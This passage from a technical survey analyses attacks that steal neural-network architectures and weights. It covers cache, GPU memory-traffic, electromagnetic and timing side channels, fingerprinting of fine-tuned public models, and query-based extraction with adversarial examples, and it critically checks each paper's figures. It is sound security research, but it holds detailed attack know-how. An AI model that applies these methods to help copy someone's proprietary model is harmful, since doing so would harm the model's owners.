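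DeepCache uses two neural networks to read these patterns. The first turns a noisy piece of the trace into a short list of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to traces of the same layer and different lists to traces of different layers, so it learns to ignore the noise. The second finds the boundaries where the pattern starts again. It learns to compress and reconstruct the trace, which works well on the smooth stretches that make up most of it but badly at the rare boundaries, so a large reconstruction error marks a boundary. The attacker then looks for each piece's closest match in a database of layers whose traces they recorded beforehand.

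Liu and colleagues drew on 372 layers from 30 image classifiers and tested the attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which they kept out of the training data. They used two compilers and two levels of the cache. At the level private to one processor core, they identified 81.3% to 95.2% of layer types and 71.9% to 96.2% of layer settings, such as filter sizes. At the level shared by all cores, they identified 95.2% to 100% of types and 92.6% to 100% of settings. The improvement is surprising because measurements at the shared level are slower and noisier, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to that level's larger size, which lets it hold more information about the victim's activity. By their count, the two test networks have only 21 and 23 layers, so a single mistake changes the score for layer types by more than four percentage points.

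The cache does not directly reveal which layer receives which output, but two layers can be connected only if the output of one has the same dimensions as the input of the other. This reduced the possible ways of connecting the layers from more than ten million to 16 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18. A database lookup can correctly identify only the layers in the database, and although new ones are easy to add, the attacker has to think of them beforehand.

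### Memory traffic and DeepSniffer

A GPU constantly moves data to and from its own memory, which is on separate chips. An attacker with physical access can observe how much data passes between the GPU and this memory and, with more direct access to the connection, which memory addresses the GPU uses. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this traffic to recover architectures without requiring the attacker to know the victim network's family in advance. The method finds the sequence of layers first, then the connections between them, and then their dimensions.

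**From kernels to layers.** The attacker must infer a network's layers from kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. The software selects the kernels for each layer at run time. It can compute a convolution as a matrix multiplication or with one of several faster algorithms, and its choice may differ between layers of the same network or between runs. One layer can also require several kernels. The number of kernels therefore does not give the number of layers, and the same kind of kernel does not always indicate the same kind of layer.

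DeepSniffer describes each kernel by its running time, the amounts of data it reads and writes, and the ratio of its input to its output. A model that classified kernels one at a time got about 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half wrong for deeper networks.

Designers combine layers in predictable ways, which helps identify each layer from its measurements. A convolutional layer often comes before a normalisation layer, which rescales its output, or before a ReLU. A fully connected layer rarely comes directly after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row would achieve little. Suppose a kernel's measurements suggest a fully connected layer with probability 0.5 and a ReLU with probability 0.4. If the previous layer was a convolution, and in known networks 2% of convolutions come directly before a fully connected layer and 60% before a ReLU, then the combined scores are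 $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ for the fully connected layer and $0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.24$ for the ReLU, which makes the ReLU much more likely.

Speech recognition involves a similar problem. Several short slices of sound may belong to one letter, and an unclear letter becomes easier to identify from the letters around it. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a standard speech-recognition method. A neural network with a memory of earlier kernels gives each kernel a probability for each of seven types of layer. A second step, called connectionist temporal classification, searches for the most probable sequence as a whole and can merge neighbouring kernels into one layer. If $X$ is the series of kernel measurements and $L^*$ the true sequence of layers, training minimises

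$$-\log P(L^* \mid X),$$

where $P$ adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which the kernels could line up with $L^*$. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know where one layer ends and the next begins. To train the system, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks and recorded their kernels.

An attacker who measures electromagnetic emissions learns each kernel's running time and data volumes, but no addresses. This is enough to reconstruct networks whose layers form a simple chain, because the attacker only has to connect each layer to the next. An attacker who watches the memory connection also sees the addresses, which make it possible to reconstruct networks with shortcuts and branches, even if the data is encrypted.

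Hu and colleagues measured mistakes with the edit distance, which is the smallest number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted sequence $L$ into the true one. Dividing by the length of the true sequence gives the error rate:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{edit distance}(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}.$$

| Victim | Emissions only | With memory addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks, simple chains | 0.06 | 0.06 |
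| Random networks with shortcuts | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Random networks with shortcuts and joined branches | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| AlexNet | 0.020 | – |
| VGG-19 | 0.017 | – |
| ResNet-34 | – | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | – | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | – | 0.068 |
| NASNet, a design found by automated search | – | 0.144 |

The error rate for ResNet-18 was 0.032, or about two mistakes in about 65 entries, counting every ReLU and normalisation layer separately. The relatively low rates for random networks with branches in the "emissions only" column apply only to the order of the layers. Without addresses, the attacker still wouldn't know how the layers connect.

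Context becomes more important as networks get more complicated. The error rate rose from 0.18 on simple chains to 0.5 on complex networks when the classifier used single kernels, but only from 0.065 to 0.104 when it used the whole sequence. Hu and colleagues also added random noise to the measurements. As the noise grew from 5% to 30% of the signal, the error rate doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to noise, which seems too strong, although most of the sequence was still correct.

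The more important reservation is that, in these experiments, Hu and colleagues read data volumes and running times from the GPU's own performance counters to imitate what an attacker would observe from outside. The error rates show how much these measurements reveal about the architecture, but not that a physical attacker could get equally clean measurements.

**Connections.** With the addresses, finding the connections is relatively simple. The victim reads its weights and input images but never changes them during a run. Only the outputs of layers go into memory and come out again later. If layer $i$ reads an address that an earlier layer $j$ has written to, then $i$ uses the output of $j$:

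$$\text{Read}_i \cap \text{Write}_j \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; j \to i.$$

Where branches meet, the GPU usually has to fetch the data from memory again because it has processed other layers in the meantime. These fetches expose the connection. The cache could otherwise hide it, since data that stays in the cache never reaches the memory chips. More than 98% of reads missed the cache in layers that add two branches together, and more than 50% did in layers that place the branches side by side. The attacker needs only a few visible addresses to establish a connection. If a layer's output appears to go nowhere, DeepSniffer connects it to the next layer in the sequence.

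**Dimensions.** ReLU layers also read almost everything from memory, so the amount of data they read is close to the size of their input. That size is also the output size of the layer before and the input size of the layer after, so the attacker can use it to estimate the dimensions of the neighbouring layers. These estimates were up to 98% accurate for most types of layer. They were less accurate for fully connected layers, which usually come at the end of a network and handle much less data.

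Knowing the amount of data still leaves several possibilities for its shape. An output of 200,704 values could consist of 64 channels of 56 by 56, or 256 channels of 28 by 28. The filter width can also remain uncertain. If a layer adds $p$ rows of zeros around its input and moves its filters $s$ positions at a time, its output height is

$$H_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{H_{\text{in}} + 2p - R}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

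A convolutional layer with an input and output height of 56 and stride $s = 1$ could have filter height $R = 1$ and padding $p = 0$, $R = 3$ and $p = 1$, or $R = 5$ and $p = 2$. DeepSniffer picks at random among the dimensions that fit. Hu and colleagues accept the random choice because even architectures with incorrect dimensions improved their adversarial attack.

Cache Telepathy calculates a network's dimensions first and infers its layers and connections from them. This gives precise results as long as the victim multiplies matrices in the expected way, but Hu and colleagues argue that it is impractical on a GPU, where the software often uses other algorithms. Their method, DeepSniffer, does not need exact dimensions, but it recovers them poorly.

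### Power and electromagnetic emission

When a chip does more work, it draws more current, and changes in current produce electromagnetic emissions. Both power consumption and emissions therefore change as the network moves from layer to layer. Attackers have usually had to get very close to the chip to measure them. According to Liu and colleagues, an early electromagnetic attack called CSI NN recovered the architectures of small networks on microcontrollers, but it is uncertain whether it would work on much larger modern networks. Another attack, DeepTheft, reads power consumption through a processor interface that software can access, so it needs no physical access, but it stops working if the machine's operator turns off the interface.

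Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, present an attack called ModelSpy that works from several metres away. Parts of a GPU constantly emit radio signals, and the strength of these signals varies with activity such as reading and writing memory. In simplified form,

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{network}}(t).$$

The network changes the strength of a carrier signal that the GPU would emit anyway, much as speech changes the strength of an AM radio signal. ModelSpy filters out noise, then assigns a layer type to each moment, using the whole recording for context. It then estimates settings such as filter width or, for the Transformers used in language models, hidden size.

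Training such a system requires many correctly labelled recordings, and labelling them is laborious because an outside receiver is not synchronised with the GPU. Xiao and colleagues found that the GPU's internal record of memory activity has a similar overall shape to its emissions, and software can collect and label that record automatically. They trained ModelSpy on memory records from 2,300 networks and then adjusted it with emissions from only 260. It labelled 97.6% of the signal correctly, compared with 92.5% without the memory records. The attacker makes the memory records on their own machine and needs only emissions from the victim's.

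The main test used 260 other networks on five consumer GPUs, with the receiver one metre away. ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of the signal with the right type of layer and estimated 94.0% of the settings correctly. The table shows these figures under other conditions. The tests of distance, walls and software used one GPU model and a separate baseline.

| Condition | Correct layer type | Correct settings |
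|---|---|---|
| Main test, five GPUs, 1 metre | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Baseline for the single GPU | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained on a GPU of another generation (average) | 70.5% | 67.7% |

At seven metres, accuracy for layer types dropped to 42.3%. A wall made little difference. Training on software and hardware that matched the victim's mattered much more. An attacker who trained on both PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used neural network libraries, overcame the software problem and identified 95.0% of layer types correctly for TensorFlow victims. Not knowing the victim's GPU is harder to overcome, though training on a GPU from the same generation often works fairly well.

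The 97.6% is also weighted by time, so long layers count for more than short ones. If a convolution lasts 99 milliseconds and the ReLU after it lasts one, missing the ReLU lowers the score for the pair by only one percentage point, even though half of the layers are wrong. Xiao and colleagues also report an error rate based on edit distance, calculated in the same way as DeepSniffer's. It averaged 0.14, with 0.079 for VGG networks, 0.15 for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for ResNet-101. In a sequence of 300 layers, an error rate of 0.20 would mean 60 corrections. DeepSniffer's rate for ResNet-101 was 0.067, but it used clean measurements from inside the GPU. Xiao and colleagues also retrained a system designed for close-range signals on the same distant emissions as ModelSpy, and its error rate averaged 0.49.

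The edit distance compares only the order of layers, so it does not measure how well ModelSpy recovers shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues also trained four of the reconstructed architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same data and settings as the originals, and the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. This shows that the reconstructed networks work well, but not that they match the originals, because a different architecture could also have reached a similar accuracy.

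Two other conditions helped. The victim networks processed between 64 and 784 images at a time, which probably made each layer's trace longer and easier to recognise than on a device that classifies one image at a time. ModelSpy's training data also included the types of layer and settings used in the test networks, though not the networks themselves. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that unusual designs, such as filters with an even width, are difficult to recover if the training data does not include them. They leave to future work the overlapping signals that would come from very large models running across several GPUs.

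### What usually stays hidden

None of these four attacks recovers the victim's weights. Multiplying by 0.3 normally takes as long as multiplying by 0.7 and moves the same amount of data, so two networks with the same architecture and completely different weights can leave almost identical traces. Liu and colleagues point out that even random noise works as an input, because their attack depends on how the victim uses the cache and not on the numbers it calculates. To learn the weights, an attacker needs a more revealing channel, such as a connection that carries them unencrypted.

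The training data stays hidden because the attacker observes a finished network, which no longer uses the images it was trained on. Choices that affected only the training, such as the learning rate, stay hidden for the same reason.

Some details of the architecture may leave no distinct trace. Yan and colleagues could tell a ReLU from a sigmoid, an older non-linear function, because the software runs different code for each. But they had to assume that filters are square, since a filter of 2 by 4 values produces the same matrix sizes as one of 1 by 8. Nearly all modern networks use square filters, so the assumption is usually safe, but an attacker who relies on it may miss the kind of unusual design that would be worth stealing.

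## From an incomplete leak to one architecture

Cache Telepathy left between 16 and 6,144 candidate architectures for its two test networks, and DeepSniffer had to guess among dimensions that fitted its measurements equally well. An attacker in this position can search by training candidates on the victim's answers until one performs well enough. The attacker can also send the victim a few inputs on which the candidates give different answers, and keep the candidate whose answers best match the victim's.

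### How large the remaining set is

Ambiguities multiply. If a side channel leaves $c_i$ options for layer $i$, and the options don't constrain each other, the size of the candidate set is

$$|C| = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_L.$$

Nine layers with two options each give $2^9 = 512$ candidates, the same number that Cache Telepathy left for ResNet-50 with the OpenBLAS library. If training one candidate takes an hour, an attacker with a single GPU needs 21 days to train all 512, and 256 days to train 6,144.

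A leak of the depth alone can remove surprisingly little. Suppose each layer has $q$ options and the attacker initially knows only that there are at most $M$ layers. The number of candidates is then

$$q + q^2 + \dots + q^M = \frac{q\,(q^M - 1)}{q - 1}.$$

With $q = 6$ and $M = 12$, this comes to about 2.6 billion. If the attacker learns that the victim has eight layers, $6^8$ or about 1.7 million candidates remain, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,500. But if the victim has 12 layers, 2.2 billion remain. The leak removes only a sixth of the candidates in that case, because most of the possible architectures have 12 layers.

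Queries can shrink the set of candidate architectures much faster. If the victim returns one of $K$ labels for each input, one input can split the candidates into up to $K$ groups, so $n$ inputs can distinguish at most $K^n$ candidates. With ten classes, three hard labels could in principle single out one of 512 architectures. In practice, an attacker needs more labels, because two networks with the same architecture but different weights can also label the same input differently.

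### Searching at a known depth

*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) combined a timing leak with an automated search. The attacker first times 100 networks of various depths and widths on the same processor as the victim's. The attacker then fits a regression model that predicts depth from running time and applies it to the victim's average time.

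The prediction is uncertain because wider layers also increase the running time. In a sample of the measurements, variants of the 16-layer VGG-16 took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds, and variants of the 19-layer VGG-19 took between 0.55 and 1.11 seconds. The best regression model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean squared error was 3.77, so it was typically wrong by about two layers.

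Duddu and colleagues nevertheless report the correct depth for all three victims in the main test. The forest predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers, and the true numbers, counting pooling layers, were 9, 11 and 13. Duddu and colleagues rounded every prediction up, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would have turned 10.15 into 10 instead of 11.

The attacker then fixes the depth and lets a second neural network, the controller, propose architectures. For each layer, the controller chooses a filter width of 3 or 5 and 32, 64 or 128 filters, which makes six options. The attacker trains the proposed network for 20 passes through the data on the victim's probabilities, with the loss

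$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \big(v_k(x_i) - s_k(x_i)\big)^2.$$

As before, $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the probabilities that victim and substitute give to class $k$. The trained network's accuracy determines a reward $R$, and the controller adjusts its own weights $\theta$ to increase the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Accuracy does not change smoothly with a choice such as "width 5", so the attacker can't calculate a gradient through it. A standard reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE avoids this problem. If $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the controller's choices, it uses

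$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1};\, \theta)\big].$$

In effect, the controller becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to a high reward.

The reward is the cube of the best validation accuracy in the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks, so accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85 become 0.51 and 0.61. Duddu and colleagues also say they clipped the reward to between −0.05 and 0.05. Taken literally, this would give every network with accuracy above 0.37 the same reward. They probably subtracted a running average first, a common step in such searches, but they do not mention doing so. Either way, the substitute learns to imitate the victim through the training loss, while the reward favours accurate architectures.

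The victims were three small networks in the style of VGG, trained on CIFAR-10. The search tried 50 architectures and kept the most accurate.

| Victim's depth | Architectures in the search space | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $6^8 \approx$ 1.7 million | 88.03% | 86.06% | 1.97 |
| 11 | $6^{10} \approx$ 60 million | 89.26% | 85.65% | 3.61 |
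| 13 | $6^{12} \approx$ 2.2 billion | 90.19% | 85.3% | 4.89 |

The exponents are one lower than the depths because the last layer of every substitute is a fixed averaging layer. All three substitutes came within five percentage points of the victim, as Duddu and colleagues claim, although the gap grew with depth.

The search could not have recovered the victims' architectures. All three victims contain pooling layers, which the search space replaces with convolutions, and the two deeper victims have layers with 256 filters, twice the maximum the controller could choose. The substitute for the nine-layer victim has 535,114 weights, compared with the victim's 309,290. These differences do not matter to an attacker who wants an accurate classifier, but an attacker who wants to know the victim's design learns only its depth.

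It is also unclear whether knowing the depth helped. Duddu and colleagues report no search without it and no comparison with a standard network, and they do not measure fidelity. When Truong and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-100 photographs instead of generated images, a standard 18-layer substitute reached 93.5% accuracy against the victim's 95.5%, without any side channel. But their victim and number of queries were different, so the results are not directly comparable. Fifty attempts cover only a tiny part of a space of 1.7 million architectures, so the good results probably mean that many architectures of roughly this size work well on CIFAR-10.

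The attack needs more queries than Duddu and colleagues suggest. They say the number is constant, whatever the victim's architecture, but this is true only for inferring the depth. Training on the victim's probabilities takes one query per training image, or 50,000 for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, though the attacker can reuse the answers for all 50 candidates.

### Shortlisting public networks by response time

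Many developers download a public network already trained on a large dataset instead of designing their own. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. An attacker who suspects this can work with a short list of well-known networks instead of billions of possible designs.

Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing the Invisible*, tested such an attack on 27 public image classifiers. Twenty-five were convolutional networks, including AlexNet and several sizes of ResNet and DenseNet, and two were vision Transformers. The researchers fine-tuned each classifier 15 times on CIFAR-10, changing the weights in all layers, to get 15 networks with the same architecture but different weights. They used ten of these to build the attacker's profile of the architecture and the other five as unknown victims, for a total of 270 profiling networks and 135 tests.

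The attacker first measures ten response times for every profiling network, or 100 per architecture, and records the shortest and the longest. The attacker then measures the victim's response time $T_X$ from ten queries, and puts architecture $j$ on the shortlist if

$$\text{MIN}_j \le T_X \le \text{MAX}_j.$$

The correct architecture was on the shortlist in 133 of the 135 tests (98.5%). The two failures were a VGG-16 and a ShuffleNet V2.

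This figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the victim's time were one more measurement from the same distribution as the 100 in the profile, it would fall outside their range with a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. A rule that put all 27 architectures on every shortlist would never miss the correct one. The timing is useful because it excludes other candidates. Shukla and colleagues observe that the time distributions of at most six architectures overlap, but they do not report how long the shortlists were.

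Narrowing the list from 27 candidates to six makes the next step much easier, because it reduces the number of pairs of architectures to tell apart from $27 \times 26 / 2 = 351$ to 15.

### Choosing images on which the candidates disagree

Nearly all the remaining candidates would classify an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly, so it would not help the attacker tell them apart. Shukla and colleagues therefore used adversarial examples, altering 1,000 CIFAR-10 images so that a fine-tuned ResNet-18 would misclassify them. The other networks also misclassified many of these images, but different networks often assigned the same image to different wrong classes.

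Unfortunately for the attacker, networks with the same architecture also disagree on such images if their weights differ. For this reason, the attack uses the five most probable classes and their probabilities instead of the hard label. It writes them into a list with one entry per class and sets the missing entries to zero. If $V_{i,j,p}$ is the list that network $p$ of architecture $j$ returns for image $i$, the attacker averages over the $k = 10$ profiling networks,

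$$\bar V_{i,j} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p=1}^{k} V_{i,j,p},$$

and gives each image a score by adding up the Euclidean distances between all pairs of shortlisted architectures:

$$D_i = \sum_{j<m} \lVert \bar V_{i,j} - \bar V_{i,m} \rVert_2.$$

The attacker sends the five images with the highest scores to the victim. The following made-up example has three candidates and only three classes, with probabilities listed in the order cat, dog, frog.

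| Candidate | Average answer to image 1 | Average answer to image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

Image 1 scores 2.34 and image 2 scores 0.53, so the attacker prefers image 1. Suppose the victim outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for image 1. This output is 0.14 from A's profile, 0.71 from B's and 0.65 from C's, so image 1 counts as a vote for A. The attacker gets one vote from each of the five images and chooses the architecture with the most votes. If the votes are A, A, C, A and B, the attacker concludes that the victim is A.

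An image can score high without distinguishing every pair of candidates. If A and B classified a third image as a cat and C classified it as a dog, all with complete certainty, the image would score 2.83, more than image 1, even though it can't distinguish A from B. An attacker who used five such images would still have to guess between A and B. The score also ignores how much the answers vary between networks of the same architecture. For one adversarial image, Shukla and colleagues found that the difference between AlexNet and VGG-11 was not much larger than the differences within each architecture.

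### Where the errors arise

The attack identified 88.8% of the victims on average over several runs and 92.59% in the best run. It used ten queries for timing and five for the adversarial images, or 15 in total. Assuming that these percentages count every shortlisting failure as an error, they correspond to the following numbers of test networks:

| Outcome | Average run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
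| Correct architecture missing from the shortlist | 2 | 2 |
| On the shortlist, but wrongly identified | 13 | 8 |
| Correctly identified | 120 | 125 |
| Total | 135 | 135 |

The adversarial images therefore account for 13 of the 15 errors in an average run. When the correct architecture was on the shortlist, they led to the correct choice 90% of the time. Perfect shortlisting would add at most 1.5 percentage points to the overall result, while perfect identification from the shortlist would raise it to 98.5%.

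The errors seem to be concentrated in two architectures. Shukla and colleagues report that the attack identified all five test networks for 24 of the 27 architectures, and four out of five for Wide ResNet-101-2. That makes 124 correct answers, and the best run had 125 in total. Unless the breakdown contains a misprint, the attack therefore identified at most one of the ten networks from the other two architectures. Those two are probably VGG-16 and ShuffleNet V2, since each had already lost one network in the shortlisting.

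Shukla and colleagues do not report how well the adversarial images work on their own, with all 27 candidates. Their results therefore show that the combined attack works, but not how much of its success comes from the timing.

### Fingerprinting with queries alone

An attacker can also identify a public network without timing it. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls the public network the teacher and the classifier built on it the student. In the paper's basic setting, the developer keeps the teacher's early layers unchanged and trains only new final layers. The attacker sees only hard labels and does not know the student's training data.

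If $F$ stands for the layers taken from a candidate teacher, the attacker picks a photograph $x$ and calculates a second image

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\; \lVert F(\tilde x) - F(x) \rVert_2.$$

The calculation starts from a uniform grey image and adjusts the pixels until these layers produce nearly the same output for both images. The result, $x'$, may look like noise to a person. A student built on this teacher passes the two nearly identical outputs to its final layers, so it usually gives both images the same label. There is no particular reason to expect matching labels from a student built on another teacher.

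The attacker prepares a set of such pairs for every candidate, sends them to the victim and counts how many produce matching labels. The attacker then picks the candidate with the highest share of matches. If that share is below $1.5/c$ or 0.3, whichever is larger, where $c$ is the number of classes, the attacker concludes that the teacher is not on the list.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 126 students with seven candidate teachers and six tasks. Each candidate needs its own pairs, so the total number of queries is twice the number of pairs per candidate times the number of candidates.

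| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct, starting from photographs | Correct, starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.1% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.2% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 280 | 97.6% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 62.7% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65.1% |

The attack of Shukla and colleagues needs far fewer queries, 15 for 27 candidates. With ten image pairs per candidate, the attack of Chen and colleagues would take 540, or 280 if the attacker used the same ten photographs for every candidate and sent each only once. However, Chen and colleagues need only hard labels, while Shukla and colleagues use probabilities and response times. The label-only attack also doesn't require training hundreds of networks, since the attacker can calculate the image pairs directly from the downloaded teachers and reuse them against other victims.

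Fingerprinting can also distinguish networks that differ only in their weights, which timing cannot do because such networks should take the same time to run. Two of the seven candidates were AlexNets trained by different organisations, and the image pairs distinguished their students. The profiles that Shukla and colleagues use may also partly reflect weights rather than architecture, because all 15 versions of each of their networks began from the same public weights. They did not test whether the attack would recognise a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

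Fine-tuning makes fingerprinting harder because it changes the layers that the image pairs rely on. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the developer fine-tuned more of the teacher. ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 became especially hard to recognise, probably because fine-tuning also changes the averages that their normalisation layers use. Shukla and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, so they present their 88.8% as an improvement. But they did not run both attacks on the same victims, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

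### Matching hardware, candidates and data

Response times are useful only if the attacker can compare them with times from similar hardware. Duddu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the same processor as the victim, and they measured the time the victim's own process spent on it, which a remote customer would not see. Shukla and colleagues sent their queries through a web interface but ran all their experiments on one kind of server. Suppose the correct candidate's times range from 40 to 50 milliseconds on the attacker's machine. If the victim's machine takes 25% longer, a typical time of 45 milliseconds becomes about 56, and the attacker drops the correct candidate from the shortlist. The adversarial images cannot correct this mistake because the attacker is no longer considering that candidate. Wider time ranges would make the mistake less likely, but they would also let in more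 wrong candidates.

An attacker may be able to correct for different hardware. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the depth of language models from response times in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They time several other models on the victim's type of GPU and calculate a single conversion factor between that GPU and their own. When they converted between two generations of Nvidia GPUs, the H200 and the A100, the average error was about 50%, roughly the same as without a change of hardware. The conversion therefore seems to add little error, but an error of 50% would put a model with 32 layers at 16 or 48. They caution that they have not tested the method across varied serving environments, where other software and settings could affect the times.

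The victim must also be on the attacker's list. Chen and colleagues tested their attack on 18 students of GoogLeNet, which they had left out of the candidates, and on 36 networks trained from scratch. The attack correctly reported no match for 13 of the GoogLeNet students and 31 of the others, but named a wrong teacher for the remaining ten. Shukla and colleagues report no such test. Their shortlist could be empty for an unfamiliar network, but if one candidate has a similar response time, the vote will always produce a winner.

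False matches are also more likely when the victim has few classes. With only two labels, a pair of images can easily match by chance. Image pairs made for VGG-19 produced 66% to 86% matches on cat-and-dog classifiers built on VGG-16. Chen and colleagues propose an additional check, in which the attacker ignores all matches on the most frequent label and accepts the result only if at least seven others remain. If the victim divided its inputs among the classes at random, seven such matches would have a probability of at most $(1/2)^7$, or less than 1%. Every identification that passed this check was correct, even with random noise as the starting images. However, the check leaves many attempts undecided. With ten pairs per candidate, only 32 of 126 passed, although 120 were correct.

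The attacks differ most in the data the attacker needs. The profiles of Shukla and colleagues consist of probabilities for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the attacker has to fine-tune the candidates on data with the victim's classes. This would be difficult if those classes were a company's confidential product categories. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the victim's answers only with each other, which works whatever the labels mean. But their attack still needs photographs that the victim sorts into more than one class. Victims often gave random noise a single label, so even 1,400 noise queries identified only 65% of the teachers.

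Duddu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution the training images came from, and propose two methods for reconstructing the training set. They report no experiments with either method, so their accuracy figures exclude any loss from poor reconstruction. Timing also varies with image size. The same AlexNet took 0.29 seconds on MNIST digits and 0.37 seconds on the larger CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker has to collect new measurements for each size.

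### What remains to be copied

Identifying a network does not by itself give the attacker its weights. If the developer left the teacher's layers unchanged, the attacker can download those weights and needs to learn only the final layers. If the developer fine-tuned the whole network, as in the experiments of Shukla and colleagues, the public weights are only a starting point for training.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this starting point helps. They attacked four CIFAR-10 classifiers built on AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They sent each classifier CIFAR-100 images and trained substitutes on the hard labels it returned. With at least 10,000 queries, substitutes that started from the victim's own teacher had higher accuracy and fidelity than those that started from other teachers or from random weights. Some of these substitutes did relatively well even though their final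 layers differed from the victim's. Identifying the teacher with 50 pairs per candidate took 700 queries, so copying the classifier required at least 14 times as many.

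## Training the leaked architecture on adversarial examples

After settling on an architecture, the attacker still has to learn its weights. They can train it on the victim's answers to photographs or generated images, like any other substitute, but some attackers use adversarial examples instead. They generate these using the partly trained substitute, send them to the victim and train on the answers. An adversarial example can be a good training query even if it doesn't fool the victim, because it lies close to the substitute's decision boundary, where a small error in the boundary changes the label. The victim's answer therefore often exposes a mistake in the substitute.

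### How one answer corrects a boundary

Consider a classifier with two input values and two classes. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The inputs that give exactly zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. An input's distance from this line is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}.$$

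Suppose the substitute has $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -10$, so that $\lVert w \rVert = 5$. The input $x = (4, 2)$ gives $12 + 8 - 10 = 10$. The substitute therefore answers "cat", and $x$ is 2 units from the boundary. The shortest way to the boundary runs along $w$ and ends at

$$x^* = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w = (4, 2) - 0.4 \times (3, 4) = (2.8,\ 0.4).$$

A point slightly beyond $x^*$ is an adversarial example for the substitute.

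To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the attacker knows that the victim has the same $w$ as the substitute, but doesn't know that the victim's $b$ is −4. The victim has labelled $(4, 2)$ "cat" and $(0, 0)$ "dog". The first label means that $20 + b > 0$ and the second that $b < 0$, so the victim's $b$ is between −20 and 0. The substitute's value of −10 is the middle of this range.

The attacker now queries $x^*$. The victim computes $10 - 4 = 6$ and returns "cat", so its $b$ is greater than −10. The attacker moves the substitute's $b$ to −5, the middle of the remaining range, which reduces the distance between the two boundaries from 1.2 units to 0.2. A query at $(5, 3)$ would not have narrowed the range, because every $b$ between −20 and 0 gives "cat" there.

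If the attacker always queries a point on the substitute's current boundary, each answer halves the range of possible values for $b$. Ten answers reduce it from 20 to about 0.02. The attacker would need about 2,000 queries spread at random across the original range to estimate $b$ as precisely. Choosing which examples to have labelled, instead of labelling whatever is available, is called active learning, and in model extraction the victim model provides the labels.

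Usually the attacker has to learn $w$ as well. *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang et al., 2020) gives an intuitive argument for this case. If inputs have $p$ values, the boundary of a linear classifier is a flat surface, which an attacker can reconstruct from $p$ suitable points on it. With randomly placed points, the attacker would need far more.

The argument has two gaps. First, the attacker can place points on the substitute's boundary, but doesn't know whether they also lie on the victim's unless the victim returns nearly equal probabilities. Second, CloudLeak sends too few queries for the argument to explain its success. Its images are 224 pixels high and wide, with three colour values per pixel, so $p = 150{,}528$, but the attack sends only a few thousand queries. These are enough because most of the substitute is already trained when the attack begins.

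### CloudLeak's selection and perturbation

CloudLeak is a query-only attack on online image classifiers. The boundary of a deep network is curved and has no simple distance formula, so Yu and colleagues use the classifier's confidence as a stand-in. If $\kappa(x')$ is the probability of the most likely class, they pick from a pool $D$ of possible queries the ones with the lowest confidence:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x' \in D}\ \kappa(x').$$

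With two classes, $\kappa$ is at least 0.5, and an input with $\kappa = 0.5$ is on the boundary. The formula in CloudLeak uses the victim's confidence, which the attacker cannot know before querying, but the algorithm generates its adversarial examples using the substitute.

The uncertain examples an attacker selects are often very similar to each other, so the target model's answers repeat much of the same information. Adversarial examples reduce this repetition because the attacker can start with many different photographs and alter each one to move it closer to the decision boundary.

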